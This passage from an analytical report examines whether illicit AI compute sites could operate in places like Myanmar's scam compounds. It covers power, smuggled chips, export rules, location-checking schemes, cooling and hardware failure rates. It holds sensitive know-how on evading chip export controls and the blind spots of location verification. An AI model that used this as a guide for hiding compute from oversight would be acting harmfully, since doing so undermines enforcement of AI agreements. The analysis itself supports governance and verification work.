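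| 8 | 15 kW | 97 litres | one drum every two days | $97 to $240 |
| 100 | 180 kW | 1,170 litres | six drums a day | $1,200 to $2,900 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 MW | 11,700 litres | one tanker every three days | $12,000 to $29,000 |
| 10,000 | 18 MW | 117,000 litres | four tankers a day | $120,000 to $290,000 |
| 100,000 | 180 MW | 1.17 million litres | 36 tankers a day | $1.2 million to $2.9 million |

The price range comes from the smuggler Petchkaew interviewed, who bought diesel in Thailand for about $1 a litre and could sell it across the river in Myanmar for as much as $2.50. A compound in Myawaddy would pay close to the higher price unless it had a legal supplier. During the February 2025 power cuts, The Diplomat quoted a source there who put smuggled diesel at 62 baht a litre, a little under $2 and double the Thai price, and said ordinary residents couldn't afford it. The fuel for each kilowatt-hour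 costs 27 US cents at $1 a litre, 50 cents at 62 baht and 68 cents at $2.50.

Small amounts of fuel are hard to cut off. The militia's spokesman told Petchkaew that the diesel came from cities in Myanmar's interior, but much also crosses from Thailand, where the river has more than 50 piers and patrols stop only some of the traffic. The smuggler Thai police caught had thirty barrels, enough to run 100 H100s for about five days but 10,000 for little more than an hour. A site with 10,000 H100s would depend on tankers, which rely on a few roads that an army or a rival militia can block.

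Storing fuel on site gives some protection against supply disruptions. Two weeks of fuel for one megawatt is about 90,000 litres, more than a 40-foot shipping container could hold. At $2.50 a litre it would be worth about $227,000, and anyone with a truck could resell it, so the operator has to prevent theft by its own guards as well as by outsiders.

Servicing also takes generators out of use. A diesel engine typically needs new oil and filters every 250 to 500 hours, or every 10 to 20 days if it runs continuously. Many generators on sale are standby models designed for emergencies, and these wear out sooner under constant load. Buying and servicing the generators, including spare ones, probably adds about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

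### Solar panels and batteries

In a climate like Myanmar's, a solar panel averages about a sixth of its rated output over the year. Supplying one megawatt (MW) around the clock therefore takes about 6 MW of panels, which would cover about 6 hectares, including gaps between the rows to prevent shading. Batteries must supply the full load for the roughly 15 hours a day when the panels produce little. That takes about 15 megawatt-hours of storage, or three current battery units, each the size of a 20-foot shipping container.

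An array sized for average output would be too small in cloudy seasons. If output falls 30 per cent below average during the monsoon, a reasonable assumption for south-eastern Myanmar, the site needs about 9 MW of panels and 9 hectares of land. Raising storage to 20 MWh would cover a cloudy afternoon but not several dark days in a row. For those, keeping a diesel generator is cheaper than buying batteries that sit unused for most of the year. If the generator supplied a tenth of the electricity, the site would burn about 240,000 litres of diesel a year, compared with 2.4 million if it ran on diesel alone.

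World average prices in 2024 and 2025 were around 70 cents per watt for a large installed solar plant and $125 per kilowatt-hour for batteries. At those prices, the larger system costs about $8.8 million. Supplying one megawatt from diesel for a year costs $4.4 million at 62 baht a litre and $5.9 million at $2.50 a litre, so the panels and batteries would pay for themselves in about two years. Remote delivery and payments to the militia might extend that to three years.

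Whether solar is worth buying depends on how long the operator expects to stay. Before interest, the system costs about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour spread over ten years, 37 cents over three, and more than a dollar over one. Fraud groups that move every year or two have good reason to prefer generators, which they can load onto a lorry. Some Myawaddy compounds have installed panels, which suggests that their owners expect to stay longer. Kinetz describes the panels as a step towards energy independence that could weaken the effect of Thai power cuts.

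Land limits how large a load solar can power. A thousand H100s would need about 16 hectares, which a large compound could provide, and 10,000 would need about 160. The smallest frontier cluster would need 16 square kilometres, nearly twice the area of Shwe Kokko, and all of it would be visible from above.

Solar power needs no fuel convoys but has other weaknesses. In Libya or Iraq, dust can cut output by several per cent within weeks, and by much more after a storm, so workers have to wash the panels regularly. Panels are also easy to steal and resell. The inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to the alternating current that servers use, are harder to repair than a diesel engine, and one failed unit can disable a whole block of panels.

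### Gas burned at oil wells

Crude oil usually comes out of the ground with gas dissolved in it. Where no pipeline can take the gas away, the oil company often burns it in an open flame, a practice called flaring. Modern Diplomacy's *Russia and Iran Drive Global Surge in Gas Flaring* (2026) explains that a lack of pipelines, processing plants and finance often makes burning the gas cheaper than capturing it.

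A generator at the well needs no pipeline. Equipment separates the gas from the oil, then removes water, corrosive hydrogen sulphide and some of the heavier hydrocarbons, which can damage an engine. The cleaned gas drives a piston engine or a small turbine, and a short cable carries the electricity to computers in nearby containers. A cubic metre of gas gives about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so generating one megawatt (MW) takes about 6,900 cubic metres a day, and a billion cubic metres (bcm) a year would supply 400 MW.

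The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) puts the gas flared worldwide in 2025 at 167 bcm. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, that gas could have produced nearly 600 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, an average of 67,000 MW over the year. The report's own figure of about four billion kilowatt-hours must be a mistake.

Iraq flared 18.2 bcm of gas in 2024, according to Enerdata, enough to generate about 7,300 MW. Libya is also among the nine countries that account for 83 per cent of the world's flaring, according to the World Bank's *Global Flaring and Methane Reduction Partnership (GFMR)*. It has recently flared roughly 6 bcm a year, which could supply 2,400 MW, or almost a third of the country's peak demand. The smallest frontier cluster would need 2.5 per cent of Iraq's flared gas or 7.5 per cent of Libya's.

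These estimates are rough, and the trends in them are even less reliable. Enerdata's 2024 figures for Russia, Iran and Iraq add up to about 70 bcm, while Al-Monitor (2026) gives 84 bcm for the same three countries in 2025. The World Bank changed its satellites and its calibration between the two sets of estimates, so some of the increase may not be real.

Real installations are much smaller than the national totals suggest. The best-known operator is Crusoe, an American company that put cryptocurrency machines beside oil wells. When Crusoe sold that business in 2025, the business had about 425 portable data centres and 270 MW of generating capacity, mostly in the United States. The average unit had about 0.6 MW, enough for 350 H100s. A trial with ExxonMobil in North Dakota used up to 18 million cubic feet of gas a month, enough to generate about 2.4 MW. A large Iraqi or Libyan oilfield burns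 far more gas than a typical American well and could plausibly supply 18 MW. Supplying 180 MW would probably require collecting gas from several flares and building something close to an ordinary power station.

Flared gas may cost almost nothing as fuel, since producers would otherwise burn it off. Even at the World Bank's valuation of $54 billion for the year's flared gas, the fuel would cost only about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Engines and gas treatment might add 6 to 8 cents if the operator had to recover their cost in three years.

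However, a computing site needs permission from whoever controls the well. In southern Iraq, state companies and their foreign partners run the large oilfields, so a site that depended on their cooperation would hardly be outside the law. Libya is a better fit because armed groups have controlled access to oil facilities, but they have also closed them. In August 2024 the authorities in the east shut down most of the country's oil production in a dispute over the central bank, and a well that stops producing oil also stops producing this gas. Supply can also decline as the well ages, and a change in the gas can force an engine to run at lower power.

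### Small hydropower

A small hydroelectric plant pipes water downhill from a stream to turn a turbine. Its output in kilowatts is roughly eight times the flow in cubic metres per second times the drop in metres. A flow of 2.5 cubic metres per second falling 50 metres gives one megawatt continuously while the flow lasts.

New hydro plants commonly cost between $2 million and $5 million per megawatt and take a few years to build. If the stream provides 80 per cent of full output on average, the construction cost comes to 10 to 24 cents per kilowatt-hour when spread over three years, and much less over the decades that a plant can last. It is easier to take power from an existing plant, as the Bitcoin mine beside Virunga National Park did.

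A hydropower plant can't be moved, and its output falls in dry seasons. Floods bring silt that wears down the turbine, and anyone who captures the valley also gains the power supply. For a patron who already holds a suitable valley, hydropower is probably the best of the four sources at scales up to about 10 MW.

### Keeping the voltage steady

A small local supply can provide enough power on average and still be inadequate, because it has little to absorb sudden changes in load. When a big customer switches on, a national grid spreads the extra load across hundreds of large spinning generators. A single engine taking on a sudden load slows down for a moment, and its voltage and frequency drop.

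Power demand from AI training can swing within seconds, because thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and then start again. Demand is smoother when a finished model is answering requests, because separate copies handle different requests at different moments. A server's power supplies can cover an interruption of perhaps a hundredth of a second, but a standby generator takes 10 seconds or more to start. Any serious site therefore needs batteries between its generators and its servers, even if it has no solar panels. Without batteries, one badly timed engine fault could stop every chip and damage some of them.

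### The cost of power against the value of computing

An H100 and its share of the cooling use 1.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity in an hour, which takes just under half a litre of diesel to generate. That fuel costs $0.49 if diesel is $1 a litre and $1.22 if it is $2.50. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 as the price customers were paying per hour to rent an H100 in mid-October, and $3.53 as the median advertised price. At $2.74, fuel would cost 18 to 44 per cent of the chip's rental income. Diesel would have to cost about $5.60 a litre to use up all of that income.

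The table adds the other power sources to the comparison. The solar, gas and hydropower costs include equipment, spread over three years, while the diesel costs include only fuel.

| Source | Cost per kWh | Cost per H100-hour | Share of $2.74 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel at $1 a litre | 27 cents | $0.49 | 18% |
| Diesel at 62 baht a litre | 50 cents | $0.89 | 33% |
| Diesel at $2.50 a litre | 68 cents | $1.22 | 44% |
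| Solar panels and batteries | 37 cents | $0.67 | 24% |
| Gas at the well | 6 to 17 cents | $0.11 to $0.31 | 4 to 11% |
| New small hydropower | 10 to 24 cents | $0.18 to $0.43 | 7 to 16% |

A cryptocurrency mine would lose money at almost any of these prices. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, calculated that on 6 December a newer mining machine broke even on electricity at 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and an older one at 3.5 cents. An H100 rented at $2.74 an hour earns $1.52 per kilowatt-hour, about 26 times as much as the newer machine.

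Mining was unusually unprofitable that week, but a diesel-powered mine would have lost money even in a better one. At the end of August, when mining income per unit of computing was twice as high, *Hashrate Index Roundup (August 31, 2026)* (Farahani, 2026) put the revenue of the most efficient machines at 13.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, half the price of the cheapest diesel power. *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2026) estimates that miners pay an average of 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for power.

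Chip rents also change a lot. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At $1.70, diesel at $2.50 a litre would take 72 per cent of the rent and leave little to pay for the chip. Fuel takes a smaller share of the rent on newer chips. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in early September and an H100 for $3.28. Diesel at that same price would take 24 per cent of the B200's rent and 37 per cent of the H100's.

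Expensive fuel has a larger effect on how long the operator must stay in business to recover the cost of its servers. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip in constant use, earning $2.74 an hour, would repay its $34,000 share of that cost in about a year and a half. With diesel at $2.50 a litre, it would take a little over two and a half years, and the operator might not be able to rely on one militia for that long.

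Chip rent only approximates what the computing is worth to the operator. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents and the price of AI output moved in opposite directions in 2026, so a site selling answers might earn more or less than one selling chip time. How busy the chips are can also affect costs more than the fuel does. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that a rented H100 running one efficient open-weight model produces a million tokens for $0.27 at full use, but $0.64 under more ordinary conditions. That increase is proportionally larger than the 44 per cent that the most expensive diesel would add to the rent.

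A fraud group would compare the fuel bill with its wage bill. An H200 server that can handle about 1,760 victims uses 360 kilowatt-hours a day, including cooling. With diesel at $2.50 a litre, that power would cost about $240 a day, or 14 cents per victim. One worker Petchkaew interviewed earned $800 a month before commission, so a month's diesel would cost about as much as the base pay of nine such workers.

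## Checking whether AI chips could be obtained

Thousands of firms sell generators and diesel, but only a few make AI chips, and US law restricts where those chips may go. A site in weakly governed territory would therefore need a seller willing to break that law, or hardware the law doesn't cover.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs the H100 and its successors, and other companies manufacture them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips use. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

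Chips become harder to track once they leave the factory. Companies such as Super Micro and Dell mount them in servers, which then go to cloud companies, universities, governments and resellers worldwide. Some owners later sell their servers second-hand. A militia could never make an AI chip, but it needs only one of these owners to sell to it.

### The export rules of late 2026

US export rules apply even to chips made in Taiwan, because their production depends on American technology. The latest version, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to any country in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (US arms embargoes).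 The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the US can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller reports the transaction.

These groups include most of the countries where an illicit site seems likely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Georgia, Moldova, Libya, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo in Group D. It has no separate entries for Abkhazia or Transnistria, so a shipment to either would presumably count as one to Georgia or Moldova. The Philippines, Nigeria, Mali and Kosovo are not in Group D. A seller can generally send chips to those four countries without a licence, with exceptions such as when the buyer is owned by a Chinese company or the seller knows of a forbidden use.

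Until November, a Thai company could import H100s without a US licence. The change probably matters most to the compounds around Myawaddy, which get many of their supplies from Thailand, across the river. The Bureau has also warned that it may impose penalties such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

A licence requirement deters only people who have something to lose by violating it. It gives manufacturers and large resellers a strong reason to check their customers, but it doesn't deter a militia. Its effect on an illicit site therefore depends on whether the last law-abiding owner of the chips knows where they are going.

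### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nearly all the evidence on chip smuggling concerns China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a US research institute, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, which is close to the number of H100s needed for a training run of Grok 4's size. The smuggled chips, however, went to many buyers.

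Criminal cases give firmer numbers for smaller quantities. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China. According to the prosecutors, investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten servers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The following month, prosecutors in Texas announced guilty pleas from a businessman and his company in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At the $34,000 per chip used earlier for servers and networking, that would be about 4,700 chips.

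The largest case is an alleged scheme involving Super Micro servers. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against three people, including one of the company's founders. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that they allegedly sold the servers to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia and arranged for them to reach Chinese customers. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), citing the indictment, says servers worth more than $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

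The accounts of the indictment give dollar values but no chip count. If each chip cost $34,000 to $50,000, including its share of the server's cost, $510 million would buy 10,000 to 15,000 chips. One intermediary may therefore have moved enough chips in about three weeks to supply the 10,000-chip test load. No court has tested these allegations yet, and the $2.5 billion is the value of everything the intermediary bought, some of which may not have reached China.

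Prices suggest that the trade was fairly dependable. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that dealers in China were selling servers with eight B200s for about 50 per cent more than the usual American price. A buyer who expected to lose half of all shipments would have to pay far more. The newspaper also estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months.

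US policy could change the premium on smuggled chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Washington allows H200 sales to China case by case, which should reduce demand for smuggled ones. A bill before Congress would bar sales of chips in the newer B200's class for at least 18 months, which would tend to keep their smuggled price high. Lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled an investigation of diverted chips in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

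### The chips nobody has traced

Another way to look for hidden hardware is to count all the AI chips ever made and subtract those with known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners combined.

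The 4.5 million is a loose upper limit on the number of hidden chips, not an estimate. Most untraced chips probably belong to ordinary owners, such as small cloud companies and universities, that don't publish their purchases. Others may be in warehouses or broken. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them and leave about a million unaccounted for. Even those could be lawfully owned and spread over thousands of sites.

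The data behind this ceiling are also incomplete. The count lists chips by owner, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. If a company bought chips openly and later passed them on, the count might still list them under the original buyer. The count also leaves out consumer graphics cards.

The count provides almost no evidence for or against a small site, because a thousand chips are about 0.02 per cent of the untraced 4.5 million, far less than the uncertainty in the total. It can't rule out even a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, although other evidence, such as the power a cluster that size would need, makes one in a border zone very unlikely.

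### Whether the Chinese trade would serve a scam compound

The smugglers' Chinese customers are unusually good ones because they have money, working data centres, and engineers who can test a server when it arrives. They also buy repeatedly, which gives dealers a reason to build a supply route. China's ports handle so much electronic equipment that a few more servers do not stand out. A scam compound has the money but few of the other advantages, and it might order only once.

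A dealer who sold to a compound could be breaking sanctions as well as export rules. Justice For Myanmar notes that Britain and the European Union have sanctioned leaders of the militia that controls much of the Myawaddy scam industry. Selling the same server to a buyer in China would avoid the sanctions risk, so the compound would probably have to pay more.

The compounds also have some advantages. Many of the people who run them are Chinese and may be able to reach the same dealers. Their orders could be small compared with the existing trade. A hundred chips are less than a thousandth of the middle estimate for China in 2024. The 13 servers that hold them weigh about 1.7 tonnes, less than one of the large generators that compounds have already brought in.

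All the smuggling cases described above involve buyers in China, and none documents a delivery of AI servers to a scam compound or a war zone. Justice For Myanmar describes offices with thousands of computers and phones but doesn't mention AI servers. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the group was investigating electricity and one eight-chip server is easy to overlook in a large office. The trade with China makes it reasonable to infer that smugglers could supply an AI site in such a place, but there is no known example so far.

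The inference is strongest for 8 or 100 chips, which a dealer could divert from a much larger order. Getting 1,000 would probably take several deliveries and a lasting relationship with a supplier. Getting 10,000 would require an intermediary on the scale of the one in the Super Micro case, and such a company would have little apparent reason to choose a militia over Chinese customers with more money. A frontier cluster of 100,000 chips would take more than two-thirds of a year's estimated flow into China.

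### What each test load would cost

The table starts from the same $34,000 per H100, and the next column adds the 50 per cent premium reported in China. As a severe case, the last column applies the markup on smuggled diesel, which can cost two and a half times as much in Myanmar as in Thailand.

| Test load (H100s) | Ordinary price | With 50% premium | At 2.5 times the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|---|
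| 8 | $270,000 | $410,000 | $680,000 |
| 100 | $3.4 million | $5.1 million | $8.5 million |
| 1,000 | $34 million | $51 million | $85 million |
| 10,000 | $340 million | $510 million | $850 million |
| 100,000 | $3.4 billion | $5.1 billion | $8.5 billion |

The earnings of a single fraud company are the best test of whether the smaller purchases are affordable. Justice For Myanmar cites a finding by Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, that one company in KK Park took more than $100 million from its victims in under two years. That is at least $50 million a year before wages, rent and payments to the militia. With the 50 per cent premium, a hundred chips would cost about five weeks of that income, and a thousand would cost a full year's.

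Shwe Kokko as a whole could afford more. By one estimate, the town makes $192 million a year in profit. If that is right, 1,000 chips, including the premium, would cost about three months' profit, and 10,000 would cost more than two and a half years' profit. But several owners and patrons share that profit, and they would have to agree to invest it together.

No single town could afford the frontier cluster, though the scam industry as a whole takes in enough to pay for it. In 2024 the United States Institute of Peace estimated that scam groups based in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos took about $43.8 billion a year. A hundred thousand H100s with the 50 per cent premium would cost 12 per cent of that annual sum, but the groups are competitors and do not pool their money.

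A group that can afford smuggled chips may still not find them worth buying. The company at Yulong Bay Park, with just over 500 workers, would pay about $4.8 million a year in basic wages if they all earned the $800 a month that one worker reported. A hundred smuggled chips would have a one-time cost of about the same amount. If they replaced half of the workers, the saved wages would cover that cost in about two years, excluding electricity and repairs. That is a long time for a business that may have to move. Buying eight chips would be a much smaller risk, and replacing about 21 workers would cover their cost in the same time.

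### Gaming cards and older chips

Much weaker hardware is easier to buy legally. The export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At 16 bits, an H100's TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls generally begin at 4,800, and additional limits apply to some smaller data-centre chips.

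Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is just above the threshold at about 5,000, and the older V100 is below it at 2,000. Eight V100s with 32 GB each have 256 GB of memory together, enough for a medium-sized open-weight model at 4 bits. But new versions of Nvidia's programming software no longer support the V100, so getting a recent model to run on one can take considerable skill.

Gaming cards may be a better choice. The RTX 3090, from 2020, has 24 GB of memory and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,300, and millions of people own similar cards. The more powerful RTX 4090 and 5090 exceed the TPP threshold of 4,800 in US export rules, although the rules are lighter for cards that Nvidia didn't design for data centres. Countries under a full US embargo, such as Iran, face wider restrictions that also cover ordinary computers.

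Twenty-seven RTX 3090s have slightly more memory than eight H100s. At around $800 each second-hand, they would cost $22,000 plus the computers to hold them, compared with $270,000 for the H100s. They would draw about 9.5 kW, about the same as the H100 server. They would be much slower, because they have about half the arithmetic capacity and must exchange data over much slower links. They would be more useful for running 27 separate copies of a small model than one copy of a large model.

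Gaming cards are a poor substitute for H100s in large training runs. Matching the peak arithmetic speed of a thousand H100s would take about 7,000 RTX 3090s, which would draw 2.5 MW, not counting the computers they are installed in. The cards would cost only about $5.6 million, but the slow links between them would leave them idle for much of an ordinary training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis and say that others need to study whether such cards could be used to break an agreement. It is already fairly clear that the cards are good enough for fraud. A compound can buy them in an ordinary shop and use them to run a smaller model that holds conversations, and no realistic chip control will prevent this.

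Chinese AI chips are another possible option. A dealer in Huawei's Ascend chips may care less about losing access to American suppliers, and much of the scam industry is close to China. But Chinese developers already want large numbers of these chips, and fewer engineers know how to run models on them. The chips seem most plausible for a site whose patron has good relations with a Chinese supplier.

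### Checking where chips are

Some lawmakers want AI chips to report their location after sale. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify that location. The draft allows data centre inspections, written assurances from companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

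A signal-based check usually relies on timing. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 200 km away along the cable. Someone trying to cheat can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

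This check would work better for some territories than for others. If a company registered a server in Kuala Lumpur but moved it to Myawaddy, some 1,500 km away, its replies would arrive too late. But Myawaddy is directly opposite the Thai town of Mae Sot, and network delays make the measured distance uncertain by tens or hundreds of kilometres. The check therefore could not distinguish a chip lawfully installed in Mae Sot from one in a compound across the river, though an inspector could do so by visiting the registered building.

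In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

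Even a reliable check has limits, because a chip running a downloaded model does not need to answer messages from outside. If it did not answer, the manufacturer would know that something might be wrong, but the chip would keep working unless it also had a lock that required regular permission to continue. Koopmanschap and Barten list such locks among the proposals for enforcing international agreements.

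Whoever controlled the locks could switch off a hospital's or a rival country's computers as well as a criminal's. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action through such a mechanism. They also expect people to be able to get around security features built into chips until researchers make substantial progress. Their study is about proving what chips are used for, but a location check would depend on similar protection against tampering.

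The bill could become law soon. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that Congress might add three chip measures to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three such bills, though Congress still had to pass the package. A requirement that applies to new chips would do little about the millions already in use. Many of those will reach the second-hand market over the next few years, and they can already run the open-weight models that a small illicit site would want.

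## Checking cooling, breakdowns and skilled repair

Once a site has chips and electricity, its operator has to remove the heat and repair whatever fails. A server turns almost all its electricity into heat, so one with eight H100s warms a room about as much as ten small electric heaters.

### How heat leaves a server

In an air-cooled server, fans blow room air over metal fins that draw heat from the chips. Nvidia lists the airflow through its eight-chip H100 server as 1,105 cubic feet a minute, about half a cubic metre a second. At that rate, the air comes out roughly 16 °C hotter than it went in. An air conditioner then has to move the heat outdoors, or the fans will draw the hot air back in.

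Nvidia allows intake air at 5 to 30 °C and 20 to 80 per cent relative humidity. Myawaddy often passes 35 °C in April, and its monsoon air is often too humid, so a hall there that blew untreated outside air through its servers, as cryptocurrency mines do, would break both limits. Because thin air carries less heat, Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* lowers the maximum temperature to 25 °C above about 300 metres and to 20 °C above about 1,500 metres, which would matter in the highlands of eastern Congo.

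Chips that get too hot usually slow down before they break. Modal, a company that rents chips from large cloud providers, saw performance begin to fall when chips reached the mid-70s Celsius (Belotti and Chang, 2025, *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*). One provider's chips got as hot as 94 °C and ran at about half speed.

Dust blocks cooling fins and filters, and moisture in the air can condense on cold metal. The server maker Lenovo warns that dust and reactive gases may damage its equipment, alone or combined with heat and humidity. The hydrogen sulphide in some oilfield gas corrodes copper and silver, so a site beside an oil well would need to filter its air carefully.

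### Air conditioners, chillers and cooling towers

Three household air conditioners, each removing 3.5 kW of heat, can just about cool one H100 server, and a fourth would serve as a spare. A hundred H100s need two or three large commercial air conditioners like those on supermarket roofs. An air conditioner uses roughly one unit of electricity to remove three units of heat, which accounts for most of the overhead in a PUE of 1.4.

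A site with 1,000 H100s could use about 20 commercial cooling units, but a chiller would be more practical. A chiller cools water, which pumps send through the hall. Large hotels and casinos use chillers of similar size, so a town like Shwe Kokko may already have mechanics who can service one.

Chillers are hard to avoid at a site with 10,000 H100s, and many sites that size add cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water. Removing one megawatt of heat this way takes about 36,000 litres of water a day. Untreated river water leaves silt and mineral scale in the pipes and lets bacteria grow. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, use no water but need more electricity in hot weather.

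| Test load (H100s) | Heat from the servers | Suitable cooling | Water per day if a tower removes the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kW | three or four household air conditioners | no tower needed |
| 100 | 130 kW | two or three commercial air conditioners | no tower needed |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | about 20 commercial units, or a chiller | 47,000 litres |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | several chillers, with towers or dry coolers | 470,000 litres |
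| 100,000 | 130 MW | a purpose-built cooling plant | 4.7 million litres |

The cooling needs backup power as much as the servers do. If the air conditioners stopped in a 300-cubic-metre room with 13 working servers, the air would warm by around 20 °C a minute. The walls and furniture would absorb some of the heat, but the operator would still have only minutes to react.

### Why the newest racks need liquid

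Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks each hold 72 chips. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) puts the power of each rack at 120 to 140 kW, about three times that of a rack of H100 servers, and lists liquid cooling as mandatory. Removing 130 kW of heat would take nearly seven cubic metres of air a second or two litres of water a second, if either warmed by 16 °C.

*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) states that liquids have up to four times the thermal capacity of air. That comparison must be by weight. By volume, which matters more in a crowded cabinet, water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as air for each degree it warms.

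Pumps push the liquid through metal plates attached to the chips and then through a heat exchanger, where a separate circuit takes the heat outdoors. Lenovo specifies purified water or a mixture of water and glycol for its GB300 rack, because minerals in ordinary water could block the plates' narrow channels. The room still needs air at 10 to 35 °C for the parts the liquid doesn't reach.

A small site can avoid all this by buying air-cooled servers, which manufacturers sell with eight B200s or B300s. One B300 server is enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Buying the 72-chip racks would also mean accepting their early reliability problems. Patel and Nishball (2025) found in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the copper connections between the chips were still unreliable after long testing, and that operators had poor tools for tracing the faults.

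### How often something breaks

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 is the usual reference for failure rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 2,100 days of chip operation. If failures are independent, a site's average time between interruptions follows from its number of chips:

time between interruptions = chip-days per interruption ÷ number of chips

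Eight chips would therefore run for about nine months between interruptions, 1,000 for two days and 10,000 for five hours.

More recent figures are broadly similar. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the South Korean company Lablup, records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200s, about 30 per cent more per chip than in the Llama 3 run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. At eight chips to a server, that is about 40 per cent fewer per chip than for Llama 3. The best result in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) is 56.6 hours between failures on 3,000 chips.

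| Chips | Llama 3 rate | Lablup's B200s | Meta's 32,000-chip job | Best 3,000-chip result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 months | 7 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| 100 | 21 days | 16 days | 35 days | 71 days |
| 1,000 | 2.1 days | 1.6 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 17 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 23 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.7 hours |

The division rule can underestimate how often failures occur, whether scaling up or down. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, while scaling up from their smaller job would suggest one every 50 minutes. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, which is about six times as frequent as scaling down the Llama 3 rate would suggest.

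A few bad machines cause much of the variation. At Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of chips whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent after its engineers dealt with recurring faults and excluded bad machines. A new site with smuggled or second-hand servers would probably start near the 2 per cent rate, and might not have enough spare machines to exclude the bad ones.

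### Why training stops and inference carries on

One failed chip stops an ordinary training job, because the others can't begin the next step without its results. A slow chip is nearly as bad, because all the others wait for it. Some training methods tolerate the loss of part of a cluster, but they are harder to set up.

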